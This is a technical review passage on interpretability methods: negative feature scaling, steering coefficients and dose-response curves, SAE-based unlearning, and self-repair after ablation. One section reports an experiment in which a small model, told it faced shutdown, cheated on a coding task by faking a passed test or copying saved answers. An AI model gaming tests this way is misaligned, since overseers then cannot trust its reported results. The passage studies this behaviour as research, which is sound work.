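The scale is limited because it needs a matched partner for every prompt and assumes that a single number captures the difference between the classes. With three or more classes, the same replacement can have a different dose for each later component that uses it. Dividing by Δ also produces very large doses when the contrast is very small. The dose of −20 in the example arises mostly because the neuron barely distinguishes the two statements. The activation moved by 2.1, less than the 3 it moved in the first pair. A dose is therefore easier to interpret alongside the distance moved.

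### Two meanings of overshoot

Researchers use "overshoot" both for moving an activation past zero and for moving it past its value on the opposite input, which can be different points. If the activation is 3 on the original input and 1 on the opposite input, a replacement of 0.5 is past the opposite value (its dose is −1.5) but not past zero. If the two activations are 5 and −5, a replacement of −3 is past zero but not past the opposite value (its dose is −0.6).

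The two meanings coincide for many features from sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Their activations are never negative and are exactly zero when the features are inactive. If a feature is active on the tested prompt and inactive on the partner, multiplying its activation by a factor M gives a dose of 2M − 1. A factor of 0 gives a dose of −1, so zeroing the feature already moves it to its value on the partner. A factor of −1 gives a dose of −3, which moves it the same distance again in the same direction.

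The true-or-false experiments show why a researcher might want to go that far. At a dose of −1, the verdict neurons held exactly the values they would have had on the opposite statement, yet the models still gave the right answer on average. The paper reports the margin between the two answers for three models, and in all three the answer changed between −1 and −3. On false statements, Qwen2.5-7B originally favoured "false" by 11.86 logits. The margin fell to 7.16 at a dose of −1, and at −3 the model favoured "true" by 0.38.

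The neurons therefore carry only part of the signal, but how large a part depends on the dose. The combined margin is the model's margin for the right answer on the true statement plus that on the false one. Swapping the neurons to a dose of −1 reduced it by 53–57%, and the paper concludes that they carry more than half of the effect. But a swap removes the neurons' contribution and then adds its opposite. If the response is linear, moving the neurons to the midpoint would reduce the margin by half as much, or 26–28%. The same line reaches zero at doses between −2.5 and −2.8, which fits where the answers changed. The neurons' share can fairly be described as about half if it is measured by reversing their signal, or about a quarter if it is measured by removing it.

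### Multiplying features by negative numbers

The best-known use of overshoot is in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which studies circuits made of features. The paper replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can write to all later ones. For a given prompt, the researchers graph how strongly the active features promote one another and the output, and they group features with similar roles. Because the graph describes the substitute model, they test it by intervening in the original. They usually multiply every feature in a group by −1, then check whether the later groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

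One prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Inverting the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" suppressed the features that promote the corresponding letters. But inverting "say _A", the group that promotes A as the second letter, had only a minor effect on the output, and the effect became visible at a factor of −5. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this partly to the group containing only one feature, while "say D_" contains six. The "say _A" group also acts on the output only indirectly, through another group. The effect at a fixed factor therefore depends on both what the group does and how many features the researchers put in it.

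Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of factors "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". To change the output, they often have to push features to negative multiples of their original values, and when they inject a feature that was inactive, they often have to use much more than its typical activation. They suspect that each intervention captures only part of the mechanism it targets. There are several ways it could fall short:

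- The transcoder does not reproduce the MLPs exactly. With 30 million features for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, its normalised reconstruction error was still 21.7%.
- The intervention changes a feature's output over a limited range of layers, and the researchers hold attention patterns fixed, so it misses any influence that runs through attention patterns.
- Several features often have similar roles, and a group may leave some of them out.

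The size of an effect is also harder to predict than its direction. After random or feature-based changes, the substitute and original models responded in similar directions one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the error in magnitude could become very large over further layers. This helps explain why the researchers had to find working factors by trial. As evidence beyond inversion, they also ablated each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, and the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted.

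*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the same method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and also inhibits features by setting them to negative multiples of their original values. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". Inhibiting the "Dallas" features reduced the activity of the "Texas" features but left features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers inhibited the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacements that were not US states sometimes needed a larger injection. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the circuit, but the larger injections may also mean that the circuit is less general than the California swap suggests.

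Some of these results are more informative than others. The method holds the patched layers at precomputed values, so some of the predicted effects within those layers are certain to appear. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

An experiment with rhyming verse suggests that a large negative factor doesn't simply damage the model, at least in that case. The model was completing a couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers suppressed features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green", repeating the intervention at different tokens. The intervention changed the final word's probability only when applied at the line break, where the model seems to plan the rhyme. General damage should have had some effect at the other tokens too.

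Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives similar evidence by comparing two features that both respond to text about green and promote green-related words. When the model was asked for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature with a negative factor changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to be connected to hexadecimal colour codes. Suppressing it changed the model's answer for the hex value of green from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, but they make it unlikely that the answers changed simply because a feature was pushed below zero, regardless of which feature it was.

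### Correcting for an incomplete feature

Negative factors can be reasonable if a feature captures only part of the signal it represents. For example, if a signal of 10 drives an output and the feature carries 4 of it, the other 6 reaches the output by other routes. If the contributions add up, multiplying the feature by M leaves a signal of 6 + 4M.

| Factor M | Feature's contribution | Total signal | What the intervention does |
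|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | Leaves the model unchanged |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | Removes the feature |
| −1 | −4 | 2 | Cancels most of the remaining signal |
| −1.5 | −6 | 0 | Cancels all of it |
| −3 | −12 | −6 | Injects the opposite signal |

Between 0 and −1.5, the negative factor makes up for the part of the signal that the feature misses. A factor below −1.5 adds a signal that was not there before. In general, if the feature carries a fraction f of the signal, the total reaches zero at M = −(1 − f)/f, so a factor of −1 exactly cancels the signal when f is one half. If the feature carried 8 of the 10 instead of 4, a factor of −1 would already produce a total of −6. Researchers rarely know f, so they can't tell from the factor alone whether they have removed a signal or reversed it.

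This matters for claims of necessity. Suppose the behaviour needs a signal of at least 5. At a factor of 0, a signal of 6 remains and the behaviour survives, so the feature is not necessary for it. At a factor of −1, only 2 remains and the behaviour fails. The 6 that remained at a factor of 0 might belong to the same concept but have been missed by the transcoder. The result would then support the claim that the concept is necessary, though not that this particular feature is. But the 6 might instead come from a separate route that can produce the behaviour by itself. The negative feature would then have outweighed that route without removing it, and even the concept would be unnecessary. The numbers are the same in both cases, so this experiment can't distinguish them. Testing for a separate route requires finding it and ablating it.

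Allowing negative factors of any size makes the problem worse. A feature that contributes only 1 of the 10 brings the total to zero at a factor of −9. In this additive model, every feature that contributes at all has some factor that stops the behaviour. Finding such a factor shows that the feature can influence the behaviour, which is a much weaker claim than that the feature is necessary.

The Dallas example may involve a second route of this kind. Lindsey and colleagues find that the model reasons in two steps, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but also has a "shortcut". Suppressing the two-step route may change the answer even if the shortcut could have produced "Austin" on its own. However, the circuit-tracing work does not depend on claiming that a mechanism is necessary. Ameisen and colleagues consider that standard too restrictive when several mechanisms work in parallel, and instead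 ask whether interventions have the effects that the graph predicts.

In the addition experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku was completing "36+59=", and its graph contained one pathway for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Inverting the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit pathway but left the size pathways mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. This is good evidence that the pathways are partly separate, since only the last digit changed.

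Inverting the features for a number ending in 6 is poor evidence about what happens when the 6 is absent. Removing the digit should make the last digit of the sum uncertain, but the model gave an 8 with high confidence. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, the inversion seems to have acted like a second 9. In Li and Janson's terms, it looks more like spoofing than deletion. The pattern did not hold in the other direction. Inverting the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would end in 2, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. When they inverted the features that combine a final 6 with a final 9, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers, which looks more like lost information. The factor was −1 each time, so the factor alone does not determine whether an intervention deletes information or inserts it.

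### Negative clamping in unlearning

Unlearning research aims to remove particular knowledge from a model without harming its other abilities. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to do this by suppressing features related to biology. They used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, keeping only those the model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the options.

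One feature in Gemma-2b-it fires on text about natural selection and adaptation. An experiment fixed this feature at a chosen value wherever it was active while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. At 0, nothing noticeable changed, and the model still gave the correct option, A, a probability above 99%. At −5 there was very little change. Between −10 and −15, probability started to move from A to C, and at around −18 to −20 the model gave C more than 99%. The feature's highest recorded natural activation was 10.88. Fixing it at −20 therefore multiplies the activation by about −1.8 at that peak, but by −20 on a token where the activation is 1.

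Farrell and colleagues conclude that zero ablation is ineffective and that negative values are necessary for unlearning. Their result fits the first claim well. Negative values were necessary to change the answer with this feature, but the changed answer is not clearly a sign of lost knowledge. A model that no longer knew the answer should have spread its probability over the four options, but this one became almost certain of a wrong option. It answered wrongly under 19 of the 24 orderings, close to the 18 or more expected from a model without the knowledge. Farrell and colleagues raise the possibility that the intervention replaces old information with new, and they acknowledge that the original knowledge is still in the weights.

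Scores on unrelated questions did not fall at any value down to −30. Past −20, the answer hardly changed, while the error the intervention added on ordinary web text grew by several orders of magnitude but remained very small. When the researchers suppressed several features at once in Gemma-2-2b-it, they could match the unlearning of an established fine-tuning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), but they damaged answers on unrelated subjects more than RMU did and the model's predictions on web text less.

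A large negative value might also work because it disturbs the model whenever biology comes up. To test this, Farrell and colleagues kept the biology features as triggers but pushed the activations along the directions of randomly chosen features. In Gemma-2-2b-it, this greatly reduced the unlearning, so the content of the original directions mattered. In Gemma-2b-it, the random directions worked just as well. The bat example used Gemma-2b-it, so its result might depend more on the size of the push than on the meaning of the feature. However, when they suppressed other features that were active on the same question, some had no effect and the rest caused large side effects, which is evidence against that explanation.

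Later work has mostly improved the choice of when and where to intervene. Two 2025 papers criticize the rule that triggers the negative value. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) finds that at most 19% of features ever reached exactly zero over its dataset, so a rule that applies whenever a feature is above zero applies far too often. Raising the threshold preserved other abilities better than earlier feature-based methods did and gave results comparable to RMU's. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) attributes the earlier side effects to the way Farrell and colleagues selected features and to their use of one fixed value regardless of context. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) most strongly suppresses the features that respond much more to the material to be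 forgotten than to the material to be kept.

The finding that zeroing does little has some independent support. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studies a model that learned an unwanted behaviour from training examples that warned against it. Setting four associated features to zero left the behaviour at 88%, which the author attributes to redundancy. But multiplying the features by 2 or 5 had no significant effect either, so the features may have had little influence on the behaviour. Keeping them at zero during further training reduced the behaviour to 0%. The experiment didn't test negative values, so it doesn't show whether they would have been necessary.

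### Measured overshoots

Few papers measure how far their interventions go past a natural reference point. *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) comes close in a study of forgetting. Fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts makes it worse at recalling facts it already knew. Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.3% on a set of factual questions after training on familiar facts only, but 17.8% after training on unfamiliar ones. Adding or subtracting a single feature's direction at the middle layer raised the second model's score to as much as 23.8%.

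The natural reference point here is the model trained on familiar facts. The researchers measured the distance between the two models' average middle-layer activations and compared it with the length of the steering vector that worked best. In Llama, the distance was 2.03, and the best vectors had lengths from 3.89 to 7.78. Across 12 features in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, the best vectors were 1.93 to 4.09 times as long as this distance.

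These ratios compare only lengths. A vector twice as long as the distance does not necessarily pass the reference point, because it may point in another direction. Dimakopoulos and colleagues report that steering took individual features well past their levels in the model trained on familiar facts, but they leave measuring the overshoot directly to future work.

They attribute the overshoot to their unit of strength, which they calibrated on a different dataset. This can't be the whole explanation, because they chose each strength by its accuracy, from a range that started at about a quarter of the distance between the models. For three of the 12 features, the best strength was the largest in the range, so the real optimum may be even higher. Their selection procedure probably also contributed. They first tried every candidate feature at one strength, about twice that distance, and discarded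 those that did not help. This would have excluded any feature that worked only at a lower strength.

The model trained on familiar facts also got between 72% and 87% of the recovered answers right, so steering seems to restore access to knowledge that the weaker model still had. In Llama, the largest gain came from pushing down a feature whose activation had already fallen as the share of unfamiliar facts rose. An intervention can therefore recover a lost ability without reversing the change that accompanied the loss.

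## Steering coefficients and dose-response curves

The coefficient α is hard to interpret on its own, even when a paper gives the norm of its steering vector v. Whether the displacement αv is large depends on the layer, the token positions and the typical norm of the residual stream there.

### Building a steering vector

Researchers usually build v from two contrasting sets of text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives the example of code safety, where researchers run safe and malicious prompts through a model and average the residual stream at one layer over each set. Subtracting the malicious average μ₋ from the safe average μ₊ gives a difference-of-means vector, v = μ₊ − μ₋. Adding αv at that layer on a new prompt should push the model towards safe behaviour, and subtracting it should push the model away from it.

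The choice of negative examples affects what the coefficient means. Setting α = 1 covers the distance from the negative examples to the safe ones, which may well be shorter when the negatives are ordinary text than when they are malicious prompts.

The strength of an intervention also depends on which token positions receive the vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add it at every position of the prompt, while others add it only at the last token or only at the tokens the model generates. Adding a vector at 300 positions makes 300 changes, all of which can affect later positions through attention. The same coefficient can therefore be a much stronger intervention in one study than in another.

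### Units and conversion

Some papers multiply v by the coefficient without rescaling v first. If v is a difference of means, a coefficient of 1 then adds the full gap between the two class averages. For vectors from other sources, researchers have to rescale the vector to set this unit themselves. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to separate honest from dishonest responses, rescale its weights to length 1, and multiply the resulting direction by the distance between the average honest and dishonest activations along it.

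Other papers rescale v to length 1, so the coefficient is the distance moved, or express the distance as a fraction of the residual stream's length. For sparse autoencoder features, a common unit is the feature's peak activation. *Many Are My Names* (2026) sets steering strength this way and calls the choice a conventional heuristic for producing text that people can read and judge. It therefore analyses the direction and consistency of effects but not how they vary with α.

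Converting between units requires the length of each one. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) reports lengths for a vision-language model steered with a vector for fear. At layers 22–24, the residual stream has an average length of about 244 to 391, and the steering vectors have lengths of 33 to 59. The table uses round values from those ranges, 280 for the stream and 40 for the class gap, plus an invented feature with a peak activation of 50 and a direction of length 1.

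| Unit | Coefficient that moves the activation by 20 | Distance moved at a coefficient of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between class means (40) | 0.5 | 320 |
| Unit vector (1) | 20 | 8 |
| Length of the residual stream (280) | 0.071 | 2,240 |
| Peak activation of a feature (50) | 0.4 | 400 |

Depending on the unit, "steered with coefficient 8" could describe a small change or one eight times as long as the activation itself. Zhou measured coefficients in units of the gap between classes because a coefficient of 1 in units of the residual-stream activation's length would have moved the activation about seven times further than any contrast in the data.

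Units also affect comparisons between vectors. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) describes refusal vectors built from several datasets, whose lengths in one model ranged from 2.77 to 5.92. A displacement of 6.8, roughly what it took to change the response to a typical harmful prompt, requires a coefficient of 2.46 for the shortest vector and 1.15 for the longest. The longest therefore looks about twice as efficient in raw coefficients, even though both vectors move the activation equally far.

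The length of the stream matters because each layer normalises the stream before reading it. If v is at right angles to h, adding a displacement of length d along v turns the stream by arctan(d/|h|) and lengthens it to √(|h|² + d²). For a stream of length 280, a displacement of 20 turns it by 4° and hardly changes its length, while a displacement of 280 turns it by 45° and lengthens it to 396. Normalisation largely cancels the extra length, so the next layer mostly responds to the change in angle. But the extra length stays in the stream, so a large coefficient also dilutes what later components contribute. A later component that writes a vector of length 30 at right angles to the stream would turn the original stream by 6.1° but the lengthened one by only 4.3°.

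### Why the curve bends

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the effect of α in a simplified model whose logits are a linear function of h and which has learned its training data perfectly. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after the positive examples minus its average log-probability after the negative ones. Tokens that fit the target concept have a high M. Under these assumptions, steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results to add up to 1:

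p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(αM(z))

An invented example shows the consequences. A model steered towards joy completes "The weather today is" with one of three words.

| Word | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mild | 0 | 90% | 67% | 16% | 1% |
| lovely | 1 | 9% | 18% | 12% | 2% |
| ecstatic | 3 | 1% | 15% | 72% | 97% |

At α = 1 the text is a little more cheerful, and by α = 3 the model gives the same word almost every time. The probability of "lovely" rises and then falls, even though the word fits the concept. This happens because a word gains probability only while its M is above the average M of the current distribution, and that average rises with α. Only the words with the highest M keep gaining probability. The total probability of the target concept's words follows an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly if those words are initially rare.

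The theory also explains why a usable range exists. For small α, the probability of the target concept increases in proportion to α, while the loss on ordinary text increases in proportion to α². The loss has no linear term because the trained model is already at its minimum. At very large coefficients, normalisation limits the loss. The logits of a full transformer approach those that v alone would produce, until the output no longer depends on the prompt.

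Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 language models and 12 concepts. The loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around a steering strength of zero and flattened at large strengths. The share of responses that expressed the concept, as judged by another model, mostly followed an S-curve. In the exceptions, punctuation sometimes became the most likely token and the text degenerated. The theory assumes that each context contains a single concept and each concept has its own set of words, so it is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the coefficient at which a real model will break down.

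### Measured curves

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured dose-response curves for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including writing in capitals, deception and imitating Marie Curie. They used coefficients from 1 to 20 at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers. Expression of the trait usually rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped steadily towards zero.

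This inverted U differs from the S-curve of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, perhaps because the studies measured different things. Taimeskhanov and colleagues asked their judge only whether the concept was present, so text that repeats "happiness" might pass. Bas and Novak asked for a score from 0 to 100, which may fall once the sentences stop making sense.

Their evidence on which behaviours steer best is less consistent. In the coefficient sweep, persona archetypes such as pirates reached some of the highest peaks, and personality traits reached lower ones. But in a comparison with prompting, steering averaged 90.8 for personality traits and 67.1 for archetypes. Imitating public figures did worst in both.

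Bas and Novak also found that vectors built from more examples worked at higher coefficients, which they attribute to more stable vectors. The vectors' length may also be part of the explanation, because they report that the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank as the number of examples grew. If they did not rescale the vectors, the same coefficient made a smaller change to the activations.

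*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) divides the dose-response curve into regimes. At each steering strength, the paper records whether the readout moves in the steering direction and how unlikely the steered text is under the unsteered model. In two reasoning models, the text was nearly unaffected up to a coefficient of 0.24 in the paper's units. At 0.85, the unsteered model assigned each steered token, on average, about half to a quarter of the probability it assigned to tokens of its own text. From 1.3 onwards, the readout no longer moved in the steering direction. A researcher who tried only 1.3 could have concluded that the vector was unrelated to the concept.

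The usable range can be very narrow. Zhou built vectors from photographs that evoke fear, happiness or sadness and asked the model to classify the emotion in new ones. A strength counted as usable if balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over the four classes (25% for guessing), stayed above 85% of its unsteered value and the target emotion made up no more than 80% of answers. Without steering, the model answered "fear" for 5.4% of the photographs. That share rose to 12.9% at half a class gap, 17.9% at one gap and 60.4% at two, but balanced accuracy fell from 61.1% without steering to 33.9% at one gap and 36.8% at two.

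Of the six strengths tested for fear, only plus and minus half a class gap were usable. No strength worked for sadness, because every positive one made the model answer "sadness" almost every time. A full class gap is a natural distance from a neutral photograph to a frightening one, but it also pushes already frightening photographs that much further. The size of the effect was unstable even within the usable range, with half a gap raising the share of "fear" answers by 7.5 percentage points on one set of photographs and by 45.7 on another set from the same source.

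Turning a component down can produce a different curve. Zhou multiplied 256 neurons associated with fear by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Multiplying by 0 reduced the share of frightening photographs that the model recognised by 12.9 percentage points, but most of that drop appeared only when the multiplier was close to 0. Testing only at 0.5 could have made the neurons look irrelevant.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, found mostly linear dose-response curves in a small transformer that runs auctions. They multiplied each of 512 features by 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, and measured an economic outcome chosen in advance, such as the seller's revenue. For 165 features, the outcome moved steadily in the predicted direction, and for 163 of those the response was nearly linear. Most of the effects kept the same direction even at a factor of 8. The researchers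 intervened near the end of the network, where few later layers remain to make the response nonlinear, so the result may not hold for an early layer of a language model.

### Differences between inputs

A curve averaged over prompts can look smooth even if no single prompt produces a smooth response. Suppose the model's answer to each of ten prompts changes abruptly, at a displacement of 1 for the first prompt, 2 for the second, and so on up to 10. The share of changed answers then rises steadily with displacement. A gradual average is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the concept by degrees.

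Averages can also hide prompts on which steering does nothing or backfires. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this using 36 sets of two-option questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable for a behaviour when the differences between its positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples overlapped little along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

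Bas and Novak, however, found no relationship between class separation and steering success across their 50 behaviours (r = −0.045). The results may be compatible, since Bas and Novak looked at the gap between class averages, and classes with a wide spread can overlap even when that gap is large.

One response is to give each token its own displacement. In one of their methods, Herbster and colleagues move each token on the dishonest side by 2α(m − ρ), where ρ is the token's position along the honesty direction and m is the boundary between honest and dishonest activations. They leave tokens on the honest side unchanged. Setting α = 0.5 moves a token to the boundary, and α = 1 moves it equally far onto the other side. These points resemble the doses 0 and −1 on the matched-pair scale, but with a boundary between classes instead of the midpoint between two prompts.

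Herbster and colleagues compared this with a fixed coefficient in Llama-3.3-70B, which they had instructed to be dishonest. Both approaches and another adaptive one raised honesty to between 62 and 77 out of 100 and kept coherence at 87 to 89. But the fixed coefficient did the most damage to general abilities and caused more repetition in long conversations. Their coherence score covers only fluency, structure and grammar, so a model can score well on it while losing other abilities. The best layer was around 26 for honesty and 29 for compassion. For compassion, large fixed coefficients severely damaged coherence beyond layer 30.

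### One strength, several strengths and both signs

Like a single patching result, a positive result at one steering coefficient supports only the claim that the direction influences the behaviour. It does not establish that adding more of the direction produces more of the behaviour. A null result at one coefficient is even harder to interpret, because the coefficient may have been too small or too large to produce the effect.

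*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives an example with a feature labelled as tennis. The model normally completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. With the tennis feature at a coefficient of 1, it chose soccer and mentioned basketball, but not tennis. At 2, it wrote about tennis and famous players. Testing only at 1 would have suggested that the feature represents sports in general or that its label is wrong. The example uses one prompt, so it shows that the conclusion can change with the coefficient, but not how often this happens.

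Testing both signs helps to separate the content of a vector from general disruption. Let B(α) be the rate of some behaviour at coefficient α. Its response has two parts:

signed part = [B(+α) − B(−α)] / 2

shared part = [B(+α) + B(−α)] / 2 − B(0)

If a direction promotes the behaviour, adding it raises B and subtracting it lowers B, so the signed part is positive. Disruption tends to appear in the shared part, because it can change the model's behaviour in the same way whether the direction is added or subtracted. The loss in the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues follows this pattern near zero, where it depends on α², which is the same for both signs.

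*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 post by an independent researcher, contains data that illustrate the split. The researcher told Gemma-2-2B that it had failed a coding task seven times and faced shutdown, then offered it a way to cheat. The researcher steered the model with two vectors, one representing calm and confidence and the other representing the difference between authorised and unauthorised actions. Steering strength was a fraction of the residual stream's norm (about 400), so ±0.15 moves the activation by about 60. The last two columns are calculated from the reported rates.

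| Way to cheat, vector and strength | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | Signed part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faking a passed test, calm and confidence, ±0.15 | 4% | 26% | 44% | +20 | −2 |
| Copying saved answers, calm and confidence, ±0.15 | 0% | 46% | 8% | +4 | −42 |
| Faking a passed test, authorisation, ±0.10 | 34% | 76% | 66% | +16 | −26 |

In the first row, steering with the vector in one direction raises the cheating rate, and steering in the other lowers it. In the second, the same vector at the same strengths reduces cheating in both directions. A researcher who only subtracted the vector would have reported a large effect in both scenarios and might have drawn the same conclusion from each. In the third row, adding the authorisation vector lowered cheating by 10 points from the unsteered rate, but comparing only the two steered rates would suggest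 that adding it promotes cheating.

The post also reports a feature for which suppression and boosting both raised cheating by about 25 points. Suppression alone would suggest that the feature restrains cheating, and boosting alone that it promotes cheating. The author thinks both interventions disrupted the model's deliberation. Alternatively, the model may behave best when the feature is near its natural level.

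This is weak evidence about cheating. The experiments used one small model, and the two AI judges agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating. The discussion site LessWrong's automated moderation also rejected the post under a rule against AI-written work. It is still worth testing both signs of the coefficient, because they may shift behavior in the same direction, and an experiment with one sign cannot detect that.

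Adding and subtracting the same steering vector can have effects of different sizes. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) added a vector for good news to three models as they read emotionally neutral prompts. At a coefficient (α) of +10, 92–100% of the prompts shifted towards positive emotion, but at −10 only 70–84% shifted towards negative emotion. The paper takes the steady rise of the effect with α as confirmation that the direction is linear. However, it used a rank correlation, which can show that the effect tends to rise with α but not that it rises in a straight line.

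Adding and subtracting a vector can also have unequal effects because of the baseline. Zhou applied the fear vector to a different task, in which the model inspects photographs of buildings after earthquakes. Adding half a class gap raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged from 27.0% to 75.7%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero. The increase was larger, but the share could not have fallen by more than 27 points.

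Subtracting a steering vector may also introduce new content, because the vector raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others, and reversing its sign swaps the two groups. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), subtracting a direction for academic and commercial publishing suppressed words about publishing but promoted unrelated ones such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The paper avoids this with a rule that lowers only the logits of publishing words. Both this effect and the overshoot that negative feature scaling can cause are reasons not to interpret negative steering as simple removal.

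### Side effects and specificity

Steering can improve the headline measure while making the model worse at the task. The fear vector made Zhou's model flag more unsafe buildings, but also more safe ones. Zhou measured the model's ability to tell the two apart separately from its readiness to flag buildings, and found that readiness rose sharply while the ability score fell from 1.52 to 1.03. That may be a worthwhile trade in an inspection tool. The result supports the claim that the vector shifts a decision threshold, but it gives no evidence that the vector helps the model recognize damage.

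At extreme strengths, side effects can hide any difference between directions. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) tested three features that all seemed to concern the philosophy of mind. At a coefficient of −1000, the model failed on one prompt whichever feature the researchers steered, so the failure was not evidence about what any of them represented. At a lower strength, suppressing a single feature left unrelated control tasks intact, while suppressing all three together damaged them. But the sum of the three directions has a length of 1.912, so the same coefficient moved the activation nearly twice as far as it did with one feature. To allow for this, the researchers compared the three features with other groups of three that had almost the same combined length.

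Moderate steering can be much more specific. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) examined 109 combinations of settings for difference-of-means vectors. On prompts not used to build the vectors, they moved the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while random vectors of the same length barely moved it. The vectors also did far better than controls that disturbed the output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. Matching by disturbance is arguably fairer than matching by length, because two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by very different amounts. The paper notes that specificity in this sense does not make the vector the model's only representation of the behaviour.

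A steering vector can outperform random controls and still change other behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steered one behaviour at a time and measured the others. Among pairs in which steering each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

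The angle between two steering vectors cannot predict such a pattern, because it is the same whichever vector the researcher steers with. The paper also tested a common safety check, which treats a vector as harmless if it points in a very different direction from the refusal vector. Similarity to the refusal vector did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusals. Researchers therefore have to measure refusals directly, at the strength the study uses, to find out whether steering weakens them.

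## Self-repair after an ablation

When a researcher ablates a component, every later component computes from a changed residual stream. Some of them may then write more in favour of the original answer, or less against it, so the output changes less than it would from losing the ablated component's contribution alone. This effect, called self-repair, can make a component that contributes a lot to the answer look unimportant, and its size depends partly on how far the ablation moved the activation.

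### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking the IOI circuit for missing parts. When they mean-ablated the circuit's three Name Mover Heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although removing these heads should have badly damaged the model's answers. They then searched for heads that had a large direct influence on the logits after the ablation, and called the top eight Backup Name Mover Heads. In the intact model, four of these eight closely resembled the regular Name Mover Heads, two copied both names equally, and two mainly copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

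Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause, since disabling random parts of a network during training could favour the development of backups. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Dropout is therefore not required, although it may have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would favour robustness in a similar way.

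McGrath et al. (2023) used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks the model to name the sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the logit of the model's most likely answer. They measured every layer's direct effect on that logit before and after resample-ablating one attention layer, which means replacing its output with its output on a different prompt. Results varied widely between replacements, so they averaged over 15. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

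The later MLPs also responded, by lowering the logit of the most likely answer less than they often did in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues call the original lowering erasure. Attention layers supplied more of the response when an early layer was ablated, while nearly all of it came from MLPs when layer 23 of 32 was ablated. At that layer, a linear fit between the direct effect and the later layers' response explained 92% of the variance. In the middle of the network, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so if an ablation directly lowered the logit by 2, the net drop would be about 0.6.

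McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference between erasure and backup with a toy network in which one component writes x and a later one responds. Under erasure, the later component cancels whatever the first one writes, so the output is zero with or without the first component. Under backup, the later component writes nothing while the first one works and writes x when it fails, so the output is always x. Ablating the first component leaves the output unchanged in both cases, even though that component contributes nothing to the output under erasure and all of it under backup. A total effect near zero shows that the output survives without a component, which is evidence against necessity, but it does not show that the model normally produces the output some other way.

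### Copy suppression

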